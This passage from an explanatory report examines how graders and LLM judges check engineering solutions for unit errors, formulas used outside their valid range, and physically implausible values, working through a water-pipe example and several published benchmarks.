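But an equation can have matching dimensions and still be wrong. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) notes that a dimensional check can't detect errors in factors such as 4π. The check also misses a dropped ½ in ½ρV² and confusion between the Fanning and Darcy friction factors, which differ by a factor of four. Tracking scale doesn't catch these errors either, because they are not errors in unit conversion.

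### The bore left in millimetres

Suppose a solver converts the bore correctly for the Reynolds number but forgets to do so in the last step, and writes L/D = 100/50 = 2. The pressure drop becomes

Δp = 0.0191 × 2 × 1,123 ≈ 42.9 Pa

If L is 100 m and D is 50 mm, writing L/D as 2 makes the ratio a thousand times too small. A purely dimensional check misses this error because L/D is still a length divided by a length and Δp is still a pressure. If the grader also tracks scale factors, 100 with a factor of 1 divided by 50 with a factor of 0.001 gives 2 with a factor of 1,000, or 2,000. The solver wrote 2, so the check fails at the line containing the mistake.

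The slip is easy to miss by eye because the digits of the answer are right. The only mistake is in L/D, and every earlier line is correct. If the solver had also left the bore in millimetres in the Reynolds number, the result would have been 75 million, far outside the range where the Blasius formula works well, and a check on that range could have caught the error.

NASA lost a spacecraft to a unit error in 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program gave thruster impulse (force multiplied by time) in pound-seconds, although its specification required newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the thrusters' effects by that factor. The errors built up over the nine-month flight, and the orbiter arrived about 170 km lower than planned. NASA later estimated that its path took it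 down to 57 km above the planet, but it could not survive below 80 km.

Pound-seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimension, so the file would have passed a dimensional check. The navigators noticed discrepancies for months but reported them only informally. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) also blamed the verification process, which never confirmed that the software met its requirements.

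Some language models make similar mistakes. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) restated the quantities in simple word problems in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm for 2 m, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% on the 1,000 restated problems, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. The failures were concentrated in two types of problem, and the other four systems lost at most 2.6 points.

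### What software can already do

Once someone has entered the quantities with their units, software can do the whole procedure. Habera and Zilian list several libraries that do this, including Pint for Python, Unitful.jl for Julia and Boost.Units for C++. The symbolic algebra system SymPy also has a units module. In Pint, dividing 100 metres by 50 millimetres gives 2 metres per millimetre, which the user can convert to 2,000. Habera and Zilian's own tool goes through the tree of operations in a set of differential equations and checks each operation.

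Researchers have also added units to proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Foster and Wolff (2023), in *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*, built dimension vectors into one called Isabelle. Allen points out that a yard and a foot have the same type in their system and differ only in value. In his own system, which he verified in Lean, another proof assistant, adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer converts one of them.

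Allen's checker also tests the conversion factors. If someone declares that a foot is 0.3048 m, a yard is 3 feet and a yard is also 0.9 m, then converting yards to metres directly gives a different result from converting through feet, and the checker rejects the declarations. As examples of unit errors in real software, Allen cites a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, and a survey that found unit inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

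A grader could in principle translate whole derivations into Lean, but the translation takes skilled work. In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 physics problems in Lean, using a library with the seven SI base units. One expert translated each problem and at least two others checked it. Translation is probably getting easier, since Allen had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write much of his Lean code. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version means the same as the original.

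### Why written solutions are harder to check

All of these tools need the unit of every number, and written solutions often leave it out. The line "L/D = 100/50 = 2", for example, contains no units. To find the mistake, a grader has to go back to the problem and see that the 50 was in millimetres. The arithmetic check in EngTrace, the benchmark by Gull and colleagues, recalculates each displayed line from the numbers printed in it, so it would pass this line because 100/50 is 2.

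A grader can also fail to read the numbers correctly. Atta-Duncan's original answer parser accepted "8.23e3" but not the ordinary form "8.23 × 10³", so it rejected many correct answers from all five systems until he added a step to convert the notation.

A grader can get around this by having a language model read the text and a program do the arithmetic. *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system for finding scaling laws in data, does something similar. A language model assigns SI exponents to each named quantity, and the system compares them, component by component, with retrieved records. By default, it allows up to two rounds of correction.

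Leaving the whole check to a language model looks riskier. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. The models seemed to rely more on rough cues from the numbers and units than on exact conversion, and they made more mistakes when the two quantities were close. The paper tested only single-step comparisons and no models that reason at length, so a current LLM judge may do better. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted unit errors into chains of reasoning and had models continue from them. GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong intermediate value and built on it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were mostly unaffected. The models often checked their work or backtracked after arithmetic errors, but frequently continued past unit errors without comment.

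Some correct formulas also fail a unit check. Civil engineers use the rational method to estimate the peak flow of storm water from an area of land:

Q = C × i × A / 360

In Q = CiA/360, C is the fraction of the rain that runs off, i is the rainfall in mm per hour, A is the area in hectares and Q is the flow in m³/s. With C = 0.6, i = 50 and A = 10, the flow is 0.83 m³/s. The 360 is a unit conversion, because 1 mm per hour falling on 1 hectare is 1/360 m³/s. A program that tracked scale and treated 360 as a dimensionless number would convert twice, calculate about 0.0023 m³/s, and mark a correct line as wrong.

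Engineers usually write Manning's formula for the speed of water in an open channel, V = R^(2/3) × S^(1/2) / n, with no unit for the roughness n. Since R is a length and S is a dimensionless slope, the right-hand side then comes out in m^(2/3) instead of m/s, and the formula fails the dimensional check. It balances only if the grader gives n a unit of s/m^(1/3). A grader therefore needs a list of such formulas with the units each one requires, and should look more closely at an unlisted formula that fails the check before deducting marks.

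Temperatures cause a different problem, because Celsius and kelvin have different zero points. A temperature of 20 °C is 293 K, but a rise of 20 °C is a rise of 20 K, so no single scale factor works for both. Putting 20 instead of 293 into the ideal gas law gives a density almost 15 times too high. Allen's system does not yet handle temperature offsets or logarithmic units such as decibels.

Angles are pure numbers in both degrees and radians, so a grader can't use the dimension vector to distinguish the sine of 30 degrees, which is 0.5, from the sine of 30 radians, which is about −0.99. Giving degrees a scale factor of π/180 solves this, provided the solver wrote the degree sign. Scale factors can't separate torque from energy, because a newton metre of torque and a joule of energy have the same dimensions and the same scale. A grader can tell them apart only by keeping track of what each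 quantity is.

Many of these difficulties shrink if the solver has to write down the units. Gull and colleagues prompt models to list all the known values with their units before they start. Zheng and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that also requires a dimensional analysis before any substitution and units on every intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for unit consistency rose from 1.71 to 1.78 out of 2, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rose from 1.38 to 1.52. These gains are small, but a checking program could also parse the explicit units.

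### How current benchmarks treat units

In TPS-CalcBench, an LLM judge decides whether the units are consistent throughout the derivation, and a program checks only the unit on the final answer. The program first converts the unit to a standard form, so that "Pa" matches "N/m²". The table shows how often some of the models gave the right unit and how often their number was within 10% of the reference.

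| Model | Right unit | Number within 10% | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.6% | 80.9% | 95.0% |
| GLM-5 | 86.2% | 76.4% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.7% | 71.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.6% | 23.6% | 100.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.8% | 4.5% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of the twelve models and MiniMax-M2.1 the lowest. The percentages are out of all 420 problems, so they partly reflect how often a model gave a usable answer. If missing answers count as wrong units, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the right unit in about 93% of the answers it gave, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 92%. Missing answers don't explain MiniMax-M2.1's low rate, since it nearly always gave an answer.

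All twelve models got the unit right more often than the number. A solver can often tell from the question alone that the answer must be, for example, a pressure in pascals, so a correct unit is weak evidence that the derivation is sound.

The pipe answer of 42.9 Pa shows why the number and the unit are hard to score separately. If the reference is 42.9 kPa and the scorer compares only the numbers, this answer gets full marks for the number and fails only the unit check, while a correct answer of 42,900 Pa gets zero for the number. Converting both values to pascals first scores both answers correctly, so any grader that accepts more than one unit should convert before comparing.

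Some apparent unit errors come from flaws in the problems. Zheng and colleagues also tested models on a larger, less carefully checked set of 810 problems, some with missing or garbled values. Unit errors were more common on this set, by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 3.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gull and colleagues do the opposite and ignore the written unit. Their program accepts a value if it matches the reference after being multiplied or divided by 60, 100, 1,000, 3,600, a million, a billion or a trillion. They allow this because correct answers often come in another unit, such as kilonewtons instead of newtons. In one round of checking, engineers solved some of the benchmark's problems by hand, and 2 of their 15 answers failed to match only because they were in pascals and the reference was in kilopascals.

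The drawback is that the program would accept 42.9 Pa for the pipe and 2 for L/D, since 2 is 2,000 divided by a thousand. The checks on the final answer, intermediate values and arithmetic would therefore all fail to catch the missing conversion. They could miss many of the power-of-ten errors that Atta-Duncan found in the same way. They would catch the Mars Climate Orbiter's error, because 4.45 is not one of the accepted factors.

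This leniency seems to have had little effect on the published scores. Gull and colleagues rescored the answers with stricter rules, one of which accepted a factor only where the written unit justified it. No model's final-answer score moved by more than 0.008, and only two models, which had been almost tied, changed places. Some of the other changes could have raised scores, so the test doesn't show exactly how many unit errors the original rule accepted.

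The lenient rule is probably good enough for ranking models, but it is not enough for an engineer who wants to use a particular answer, because a factor of a thousand then matters a great deal. EngTrace's problem generator already has the unit of every intermediate value, so a stricter rule would mainly require extracting the units from the model's response.

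## How can a grader tell that a formula was used outside its valid range?

A units check cannot show whether a solver chose the right friction formula for the water pipe, because the laminar and turbulent formulas both calculate one dimensionless number, f, from another, Re.

Formulas have limited ranges for two main reasons. Engineers derive some of them by leaving out an effect that is small under certain conditions. The laminar friction factor, f = 64/Re, follows exactly from the equations of motion as long as the fluid moves in orderly layers, but it fails when eddies form. Other formulas, such as the Blasius formula, are fits to measurements and are unverified outside the measured range. An applicability condition usually limits one quantity, often a dimensionless number that compares the neglected effect with an effect the formula keeps.

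### Checking a formula against its condition

The check goes like this:

1. List every formula the solver used, including those that appear only as substituted numbers.
2. Look up the applicability condition of each one.
3. Compute the deciding quantity from the data in the problem.
4. Compare it with the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if a later result changes a value that the deciding quantity depends on.

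The table gives typical conditions from several branches of engineering. Most of the limits are round numbers that engineers use by convention.

| Formula | Deciding quantity | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laminar friction factor in a round pipe, f = 64/Re | Reynolds number | Below about 2,000 |
| Bernoulli's equation for a gas, with constant density | Mach number | Below about 0.3 |
| Cooling of a solid treated as having one temperature throughout ("lumped capacitance") | Biot number: resistance to heat flow inside the solid, divided by resistance at its surface | Below about 0.1 |
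| Euler's buckling load for a column | Slenderness: effective length divided by the radius of gyration, which measures how far the cross-section spreads | Above about 90 for steel that yields at 250 MPa |
| Elastic bending stress in a beam | Largest stress | Below the elastic limit |
| Stokes's settling speed for a small particle in air | Knudsen number: distance an air molecule travels between collisions, divided by the particle's size | Far below 1 |

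Some formulas have more than one condition. Stokes's formula also needs a low Reynolds number. The Blasius formula needs a smooth wall as well as a suitable Reynolds number, so a grader who checked only the Reynolds number would accept that formula for a badly corroded pipe.

Step 5 matters when the deciding quantity depends on the answer. Suppose the problem gives the pressure drop in the water pipe, 42.9 kPa, and asks for the speed. The solver can't calculate the Reynolds number without the speed, so they have to assume a regime. The laminar formula gives 33.5 m/s, but the Reynolds number at that speed is about 1.7 million, which is too high for laminar flow. A careful solver would notice this and switch to a turbulent formula, which gives 1.5 m/s. A grader should look for that second check in any solution that begins by assuming a regime.

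### Two errors with the friction formulas

In the original problem, the Reynolds number is 74,900 and the laminar formula gives f = 64/74,900 ≈ 0.00085. The resulting pressure drop is about 1.9 kPa, while the correct value is 42.9 kPa. The wrong value is unremarkable for a water pipe, but an engineer who used it to choose a pump would get less than a twentieth of the pressure needed.

A grader with a reference answer would mark 1.9 kPa wrong without knowing why. To find out, the grader can calculate what the likely wrong formula would give and check whether the solver's answer matches. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, did this for 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science. For each mechanism, they wrote closely matched problems, with one inside the standard formula's valid range and one outside it.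 Across 16 set-ups of openly available models, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers to the out-of-range problems were within 2% of the standard formula's value.

The other error leaves no such trace. Suppose the liquid has the same density as water but 63 times the viscosity. The Reynolds number is then about 1,190, so the flow is laminar, but the solver uses the Blasius formula anyway:

- Laminar formula: f = 64/1,190 ≈ 0.054
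- Blasius formula: f = 0.3164/1,190^0.25 ≈ 0.054

The curves of the two formulas happen to cross at this Reynolds number, so both give a pressure drop of 121 kPa. The final answer, the units and every intermediate value are correct, so EngTrace's numerical checks and a plausibility check would both pass this solution. Only a grader who compares the Reynolds number with the condition for the Blasius formula will find the mistake. The mistake starts to matter when somebody reuses the method for another fluid. At 100 times the viscosity of water, the Blasius formula gives 136 kPa instead of 192 kPa.

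Ran and colleagues designed their problems to avoid such coincidences. They kept a problem template only if the standard formula was within 2% of the correct answer inside its range and at least 15% off outside it, so a grader can usually detect a regime error from the final answer alone. This is sensible for a benchmark, but someone grading a real calculation can't choose the conditions.

Regime errors are often too small for an order-of-magnitude estimate to catch. Ran and colleagues took 97 textbook problems in which one changed condition pushes the original formula out of its valid range. The median error from using that formula anyway was 51%. One example from their paper is the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air from 280 parts per million. A straight-line formula that works for small increases gives 5.35 W/m², while the logarithmic formula gives 3.71 W/m², and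 both values look reasonable.

Some rubrics are unclear about how to score such an error. In EngJudge, Wasiq and colleagues count "used an equation outside its valid range" as a major error, which leaves 3 points out of 10. But using the laminar formula for a turbulent pipe is also a wrong governing equation, which scores 0 under the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues put wrong equations and violated conditions into a single error type. This avoids the problem but doesn't distinguish a solver who doesn't know the right formula from one who didn't check the regime.

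### The Mach number proof

A grader can also check the regime when the answer contains no number. For example, one task from Zheng and colleagues is to prove that a body's pressure, lift and wave-drag coefficients stop depending on the Mach number M when M is very large. The pressure coefficient Cp is the rise in pressure at the body's surface divided by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air.

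At hypersonic speeds, a strong shock wave lies close to the body. If the shock makes an angle β with the oncoming flow, the pressure coefficient behind it is

Cp = 4/(γ + 1) × (sin²β − 1/M²)

where γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. As M grows, the term 1/M² vanishes and β settles at a value that depends only on γ and the angle of the surface. Cp therefore settles too. Lift and wave drag come from adding up the pressure over the body, so their coefficients also become constant. For a wedge that turns the flow by 10°, Cp is about 0.077 at Mach 20 and approaches 0.072 at higher speeds.

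GPT-5.2 instead used the theory of small disturbances, also called linearised supersonic theory. It stretched the coordinates across the flow by a factor of √(M² − 1), after which the Mach number no longer appeared in the equation for the disturbance. This looks like the required result, but the Mach number is still present in the condition at the body's surface. For a wedge that turns the flow by an angle θ in radians, the same theory gives

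Cp = 2θ/√(M² − 1)

which keeps falling towards zero as M rises. At Mach 2, this formula gives 0.20 for the 10° wedge, not far from the 0.25 that the shock relations give. At Mach 20 it gives 0.017, less than a quarter of the correct value. The theory therefore doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-5.2 drew from it.

The linearised theory holds only if the product Mθ is well below 1. For the 10° wedge, Mθ is 0.35 at Mach 2 and 3.5 at Mach 20. The task lets M grow without limit, so the condition eventually fails for any body, however thin. A grader whose notes gave only "valid for supersonic flow" as the range would have missed this.

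GLM-5's proof uses the same quantity, the hypersonic similarity parameter K. For slender bodies, Cp = f(K)/M². When K is large, f grows in proportion to K², so M cancels and Cp depends only on the angle.

GLM-5 deserved a much higher score than GPT-5.2's 20, but 100 looks generous. In the excerpt that Zheng and colleagues print, GLM-5 writes that f(K) itself tends to 2 sin²θ. If that were true, Cp would shrink to zero as 1/M². The excerpts are shortened, so the full proof may have been more careful, but the judge may also have credited the right theory and checked the algebra less closely.

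### Conditions that a program can look up

Even with a good rubric, an LLM judge must be able to identify where each formula stops working. Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula held in each of their problems. It rejected the formula in 32% of the problems where the formula failed and in 6% of those where it held. At that rate, a judge would miss about two thirds of regime errors. Stronger judges would probably do much better, since frontier models with reasoning enabled solved 97% to 99% of a separate set of 46 problems that required detecting a change of regime.

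A solver's remarks about the regime are weak evidence too. When DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong answer to a problem outside the standard formula's valid range, the answer matched that formula's value about as often when the model had called the formula invalid (53%) as when it had called it valid (52%). Graders should therefore check which formula the solver substituted numbers into, and give little credit for just naming the right regime.

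One way to help a judge is to write the conditions down. Zheng and colleagues compiled a knowledge base of 847 equations, correlations and physical bounds from three sources on high-speed flight. Each entry contains:

- the equation
- the regime in which it applies, such as a Mach number above 5
- the area of physics it belongs to
- its applicability conditions
- a short description of what goes wrong when someone misapplies it

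A search program picks out clues about the regime from the problem, such as the Mach number range or the type of boundary condition, and uses them to rank the entries. The highest-ranked entries go into the solver's prompt, with an instruction to choose among them and justify the choice against the stated conditions. Zheng and colleagues built this system to help models solve problems, and it raised the models' scores. A judge could also use the same entries.

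Finding the right handbook entry is probably easier for a judge than for a solver. On 17 of Ran and colleagues' mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 23% of the time without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. A solver has to search the handbook for a formula that fits the problem, whereas a judge can look up the validity condition for the formula used in the solution. The judge still has to recognise that formula, which may appear only as a line of numbers.

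EngTrace's problem generator chooses values relative to the boundary of a formula's valid range. For a thin film of liquid running down a wall, for example, the program redraws the values until the film's Reynolds number is below 1,500. In signal-processing problems, it picks sampling rates above or below the Nyquist rate, which is twice the highest frequency in the signal. Below that rate, a high frequency shows up in the samples as a false lower one, an effect called aliasing. The same program writes the reference solution, so each problem comes with the correct formula for its regime.

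In five of EngTrace's 150 templates, the answer includes a classification, such as "laminar" or "turbulent", and a program checks that the response ends with the right label. Six other templates also ask for a label, such as whether aliasing occurred, but the program doesn't check it. The label check is useful, but a solver could write "turbulent" and then use the laminar formula, an error that would show only in the numbers. A solution can also misstate a rule and still have correct numbers. Gull and colleagues planted such errors, and none of their deterministic checks flagged them.

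Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AeroTherm-GPT*, went further and turned conditions into small programs. Their system writes simulation code for heat shields and checks it against a library of constraints. Each constraint has a source, a scope (the situations in which it applies), a severity, a program that tests it and advice on how to repair a violation. One of them concerns the Fourier number:

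Fo = kΔt/(ρcΔx²) ≤ 1/2

Here k is the material's thermal conductivity, ρ its density and c its specific heat, while Δt is the simulation's time step and Δx the spacing of its grid points. Above the limit, small numerical errors can grow at every step until the results are meaningless. The limit of 1/2 is standard for a simple step-by-step method in one dimension. The same method has a limit of 1/4 on a square two-dimensional grid, and some other methods have no such limit.

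The system checks units first, then physics, then numerical conditions such as the Fourier number (Fo), and stops at the first failure. The order matters because a unit error can look like a regime error. If Fo should be 0.4 but someone enters the conductivity a thousand times too large, the calculated Fo is 400, and the natural reaction would be to shorten the time step, even though it was already correct. Likewise, if a solver left the pipe's bore in millimetres when calculating the Reynolds number, a grader who skipped the units check might blame the friction formula.

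AeroTherm-GPT's checks run on code, where a program can read k and Δx directly. For a written derivation, a grader first has to extract those values, as it does with units. A library of conditions also can't catch violations of conditions it doesn't contain. The system succeeded on 88.7% of all its tasks but only 67.7% of the 31 tasks with non-standard materials, and Qiao and colleagues name missing constraints for new materials as one cause.

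### Conditions that need judgement

Sometimes the problem states the regime in words and gives no number to compare. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) tested models on UTQA, a set of 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. Many of the questions depend on whether a process is reversible, which requires it to happen slowly enough for the gas to stay close to equilibrium throughout. A common mistake was to use formulas for slow processes when the question clearly described a fast one.

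In one example, a piston compresses a monatomic gas to half its volume within a millisecond. Heat has almost no time to escape, so a solver may use the textbook formula for reversible compression without heat loss. This formula multiplies the absolute temperature by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so a gas that starts at 300 K ends at 476 K. But such a fast compression creates shock waves that heat the gas further, so 476 K is a lower bound. If the outside pressure jumped at once to its final value and stayed there, the gas would reach 900 K. A grader has to treat "within a millisecond" as part of the data, and should accept 476 K from a solver who calls it a minimum but mark it wrong from one who gives it as the temperature.

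Transition zones are harder to grade because both formulas may be wrong. If the liquid in the pipe has 25 times the viscosity of water, the Reynolds number is about 3,000, between the laminar and turbulent ranges. The laminar formula gives a pressure drop of 48 kPa and the Blasius formula gives 96 kPa. The real flow may switch between the two regimes. A good solution would include that caveat and both values, or use the higher value if the purpose is to choose a pump. A grader with a single reference value could easily mark that solution down. Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by keeping conditions well away from the transition range.

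Engineers also disagree about where some limits lie. Many textbooks put the end of laminar pipe flow at a Reynolds number of 2,300 instead of 2,000, so a grader shouldn't deduct marks for using the laminar formula at 2,200. The Biot number is harder to check because its value depends on which length the solver uses. For a sphere, some engineers use the radius and others use the volume divided by the surface area, which is a third of the radius. The same sphere can therefore have a Biot number of 0.2 or 0.067, on either side of the usual limit of 0.1.

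Guo, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem*, studied the case this limit is meant for, a solid plunged into a fluid at a different temperature. They point out that engineers usually justify simplified models, such as treating the solid as having a single temperature, by rules of thumb, without proving how accurate the models are. The Biot number is also an estimate, because it relies on heat-transfer formulas that typically cover only a few standard shapes. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error from the single-temperature model, including for solids made of several materials. A grader could compare a bound like this with the accuracy the problem requires, which is a better test than checking whether the Biot number is just below or just above 0.1.

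The same reasoning applies when a solver knowingly goes outside a formula's usual range. If the water in the smooth pipe moves at 3 m/s, the Reynolds number is about 150,000, above the range where the Blasius formula works best. The formula then gives a friction factor about 3% lower than Prandtl's formula for smooth pipes, which holds at much higher Reynolds numbers. That error is small enough for a first estimate of pump size, and a solver who mentions the limit and the likely error should keep full marks. Some formulas, such as Churchill's for pipe friction, cover laminar and turbulent flow in one expression, so a solver who uses one doesn't need to identify the regime.

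However, a small error in the answer does not by itself excuse using a formula outside its range. The solver who used the Blasius formula at a Reynolds number of 1,190 had almost no error only because the Blasius and laminar friction-factor curves cross there. To earn the marks for formula selection, the solver would have had to point out that crossing.

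## How can a grader judge whether a value is physically plausible?

A plausibility check tests the value itself, regardless of how it was derived. An engineer who sees a pump efficiency of 130% knows something is wrong before reading the working. A grader can look for five signs of error, listed here from most to least conclusive: impossible values, broken conservation laws, wrong behaviour in limiting cases, disagreement with a rough estimate, and values outside the range engineers usually see.

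### Impossible values

Some values contradict a physical law. Mass, density and absolute temperature can't be negative, and no heat engine can have an efficiency above the Carnot limit, 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. For an engine working between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 50%, so an efficiency of 55% is as impossible as one of 130%, although it looks more reasonable.

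A value beyond such a limit proves that there is an error somewhere, possibly in the problem's own data, but most wrong answers are physically possible, so a value within the limit is only weak evidence that the answer is right. The grader can also get the limit wrong. A grader who put the two temperatures into the Carnot formula in Celsius would calculate a limit of 1 − 27/327, or 92%, instead of the correct 50%, and would accept an engine with an efficiency of 60%.

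Many limits depend on other values in the problem, so a fixed table of bounds isn't enough. *PhysDox* (2026), which tests models on plans for measuring signals from the body, gives the example of a model recommending that a muscle signal be sampled at 500 Hz to save power. The signal has components at 500 Hz, so the sampling rate has to be above 1,000 Hz. A rate of 500 Hz looks ordinary on its own, and the advice reads like a sensible compromise.

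### Broken conservation laws

In steady operation, mass and energy must each leave a system at the same rate they enter it. If a solution has 3 kg/s of water entering a tank and 4 kg/s leaving while the level stays constant, at least one figure is wrong or the solver has missed an inlet.

A balance can also close when the flows are wrong. If the solver found the last outflow by subtracting the others from the inflow, the total will match even if the others are wrong. A grader who balances the wrong quantity will reject correct work, for example by balancing volume across a compressor, where the air leaving takes up less volume than the air entering but has the same mass.

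### Limiting cases

A limiting case tests a formula by taking one quantity to an extreme where the answer is known. For example, as the length of a pipe shrinks to zero, the pressure drop must too. GPT-5.2's Mach number proof fails this kind of test because the pressure coefficient in its theory keeps falling towards zero at high Mach numbers instead of levelling off.

A failed test shows that the formula is wrong at that extreme, which matters only if the problem involves that extreme. The Blasius formula gives far too small a friction factor at very low speeds, but it is still the right formula for the water pipe. A limiting case also can't detect a wrong constant. If the solver forgot to halve ρV², the calculated pressure drop still goes to zero as the pipe's length does.

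### Rough estimates and typical ranges

A grader can roughly estimate how large an answer should be. Friction factors in ordinary water pipes are mostly between about 0.01 and 0.05, so the pressure falls by one dynamic pressure every 20 to 100 internal diameters. The pipe in the example is 2,000 diameters long, so the pressure should fall by 20 to 100 dynamic pressures, or about 22 to 112 kPa.

An answer outside that range is probably wrong, but the estimate can be wrong too. This estimate uses the Darcy–Weisbach equation, as the solution does, so a grader who remembered the equation without its ½ would repeat the solver's mistake. An estimate that uses a different method is better evidence.

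Typical ranges from practice are an even weaker check. Designers of heating and cooling systems usually choose water pipes that lose about 100 to 400 Pa per metre. The correct answer for the example is 429 Pa per metre, slightly above that range, because the solver had to use the pipe given in the problem and could not choose one as a designer would.

### What plausibility catches in the pipe example

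The table compares the correct pressure drop with five answers that rest on mistakes from the earlier sections.

| Answer | Mistake | Drop in dynamic pressures | Within the rough estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.9 kPa | None | 38 | Yes |
| 42.9 Pa | Bore left in millimetres | 0.04 | No, about 500 times too low |
| 1.9 kPa | Laminar formula | 1.7 | No, about 12 times too low |
| 10.7 kPa | Fanning factor in the Darcy–Weisbach equation | 10 | No, about half the lower limit |
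| 44.9 kPa | Friction factor assumed | 40 | Yes |
| 86 kPa | ρV² not halved | 76 | Yes |

None of these values is impossible in itself, but a pressure drop of 42.9 Pa is implausible for a pipe 2,000 diameters long. The drop is only 4% of the flow's dynamic pressure of about 1.1 kPa, so the friction factor would have to be about 0.00002, far below that of any ordinary water pipe.

The laminar formula's 1.9 kPa would pass a casual look because it is positive, it exceeds the dynamic pressure, and a few kilopascals is an ordinary loss for a water pipe. A grader has to work out the rough estimate to see that 1.9 kPa is too low. The estimate doesn't rule out the 86 kPa, because its range spans a factor of five and that value is wrong by only a factor of two. The grader could narrow the range by calculating the Reynolds number and looking up the friction factor for a smooth pipe, but that would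 amount to solving the problem again.

Plausibility checks therefore catch large errors and miss moderate ones, including in more complicated problems. Wasiq and colleagues describe a solution that left out part of a satellite's rotation and underestimated its angular momentum by about 45%. Few engineers would notice this error without redoing the calculation.

### Why intermediate values need checking

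Two large errors can cancel and leave a perfectly plausible answer. Suppose the solver leaves the bore in millimetres, so that L/D is 2, and also enters the density as 998,000 because they converted it to grams per cubic metre. The dynamic pressure comes out at 1,123,000 Pa, and the last line is

Δp = 0.0191 × 2 × 1,123,000 ≈ 42,900 Pa

The final answer is exactly right, and EngTrace's lenient rule on units would also accept both wrong intermediate values. A plausibility check catches them easily, because a 100 m pipe with a 50 mm bore is more than two bores long, and water moving at walking pace can't have a dynamic pressure of 11 atmospheres. The pressure error would matter to anyone who reused that value to calculate the loss in a valve.

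Smaller errors can cancel without producing any suspicious value. If the solver forgets to halve ρV² and misreads the length as 50 m, the answer is again 42.9 kPa. The resulting dynamic pressure of 2.2 kPa and L/D of 1,000 both look reasonable. A grader would find these mistakes only by comparing the working with the given data and the formula.

An implausible intermediate value can also reveal that a calculation assumed the wrong regime. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating air as a perfect gas at Mach 22. For air that starts at about 227 K, the perfect-gas formulas give a temperature of more than 21,000 K behind a head-on shock wave. Real air stays far cooler because breaking its molecules apart absorbs much of the energy. The grader has to know how hot air behaves to recognize the error, because no simple bound on temperature would rule out the number.

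An intermediate value can also be ordinary in general but impossible at a particular place. In an example from Wasiq and colleagues, a model calculated a pressure of about 364 kPa at a nozzle's exit. Many nozzles contain water at such pressures, but this one discharged a free jet into open air, so the exit pressure had to be atmospheric.

### EngJudge's sanity check

EngJudge puts several of these checks into one prompt. The LLM judge receives the question, the whole solution and the reference solution. It checks for values with impossible signs or outside physical limits, unreasonable magnitudes (such as a stress far above the material's strength) and violations of the conservation of mass, energy or momentum. It lists each suspect value with a reason and a severity, then passes or fails the solution. Only that pass or fail affects the final score, which a failure lowers by a tenth.

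The prompt doesn't clearly separate impossible values from unusual ones. Its examples of violations include both energy created from nothing and a stress above the yield strength that the solver doesn't comment on. Such a stress can be a correct result, since the part may be too thin. The prompt doesn't specify how severe a violation must be to fail the solution, so a strict judge could deduct the same amount for both.

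Giving the judge the reference solution also makes the plausibility check easier. If an answer gives a pressure drop of 42.9 Pa and the reference gives 42.9 kPa, the judge could call the answer unreasonable just by comparing the two, without any physical reasoning. This is fine for grading a benchmark, but it is little evidence that the judge would notice the same error in a new calculation that has no reference.

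The judge reports only the violations it finds, so a reader can't tell which limits it checked. This is a weakness because a model can have learned a limit and still not apply it, as Yang and Wang found with overloaded steel beams. A better prompt would require the judge to write each limit next to the value and compare the two.

EngJudge also grades the solver's own plausibility checks, in the physical interpretation stage. The judge takes off 4 points out of 10 if a result looks slightly unusual and the solver doesn't check its magnitude, and all 10 if the solver defends an impossible result as normal.

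### Where language models and experts disagree

Gull and colleagues had three LLM judges and three experts from the relevant branch of engineering rate each of the 150 problem templates in EngTrace from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity. The median LLM and expert ratings differed by an average of 0.587 for plausibility but only 0.187 for mathematical correctness.

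The gap for clarity was even wider, at 0.787, but clarity is partly a matter of taste. Of the two ratings that concern the engineering itself, plausibility seems much harder to automate. This evidence is indirect because the raters assessed problems, not solutions. However, the judge in TPS-CalcBench did grade solutions, and Zheng and colleagues found it more lenient on plausibility than on any other criterion.

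One likely reason is that a judge can check the mathematics from what is on the page, while plausibility often depends on facts that the page leaves out. One EngTrace problem, for example, involved compressing organic compounds. All three experts solved it by hand and got the reference answer. Two approved the problem, but the third rejected it because the compounds would have been above the temperatures at which they break down, which could not be seen from the formula, units or arithmetic.

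Gull and colleagues then changed the template to keep the compounds below those temperatures, and all three experts approved it. An expert's objection can become a rule that a program applies to every later problem, although someone still has to notice the difficulty first.

### Correct values that look wrong

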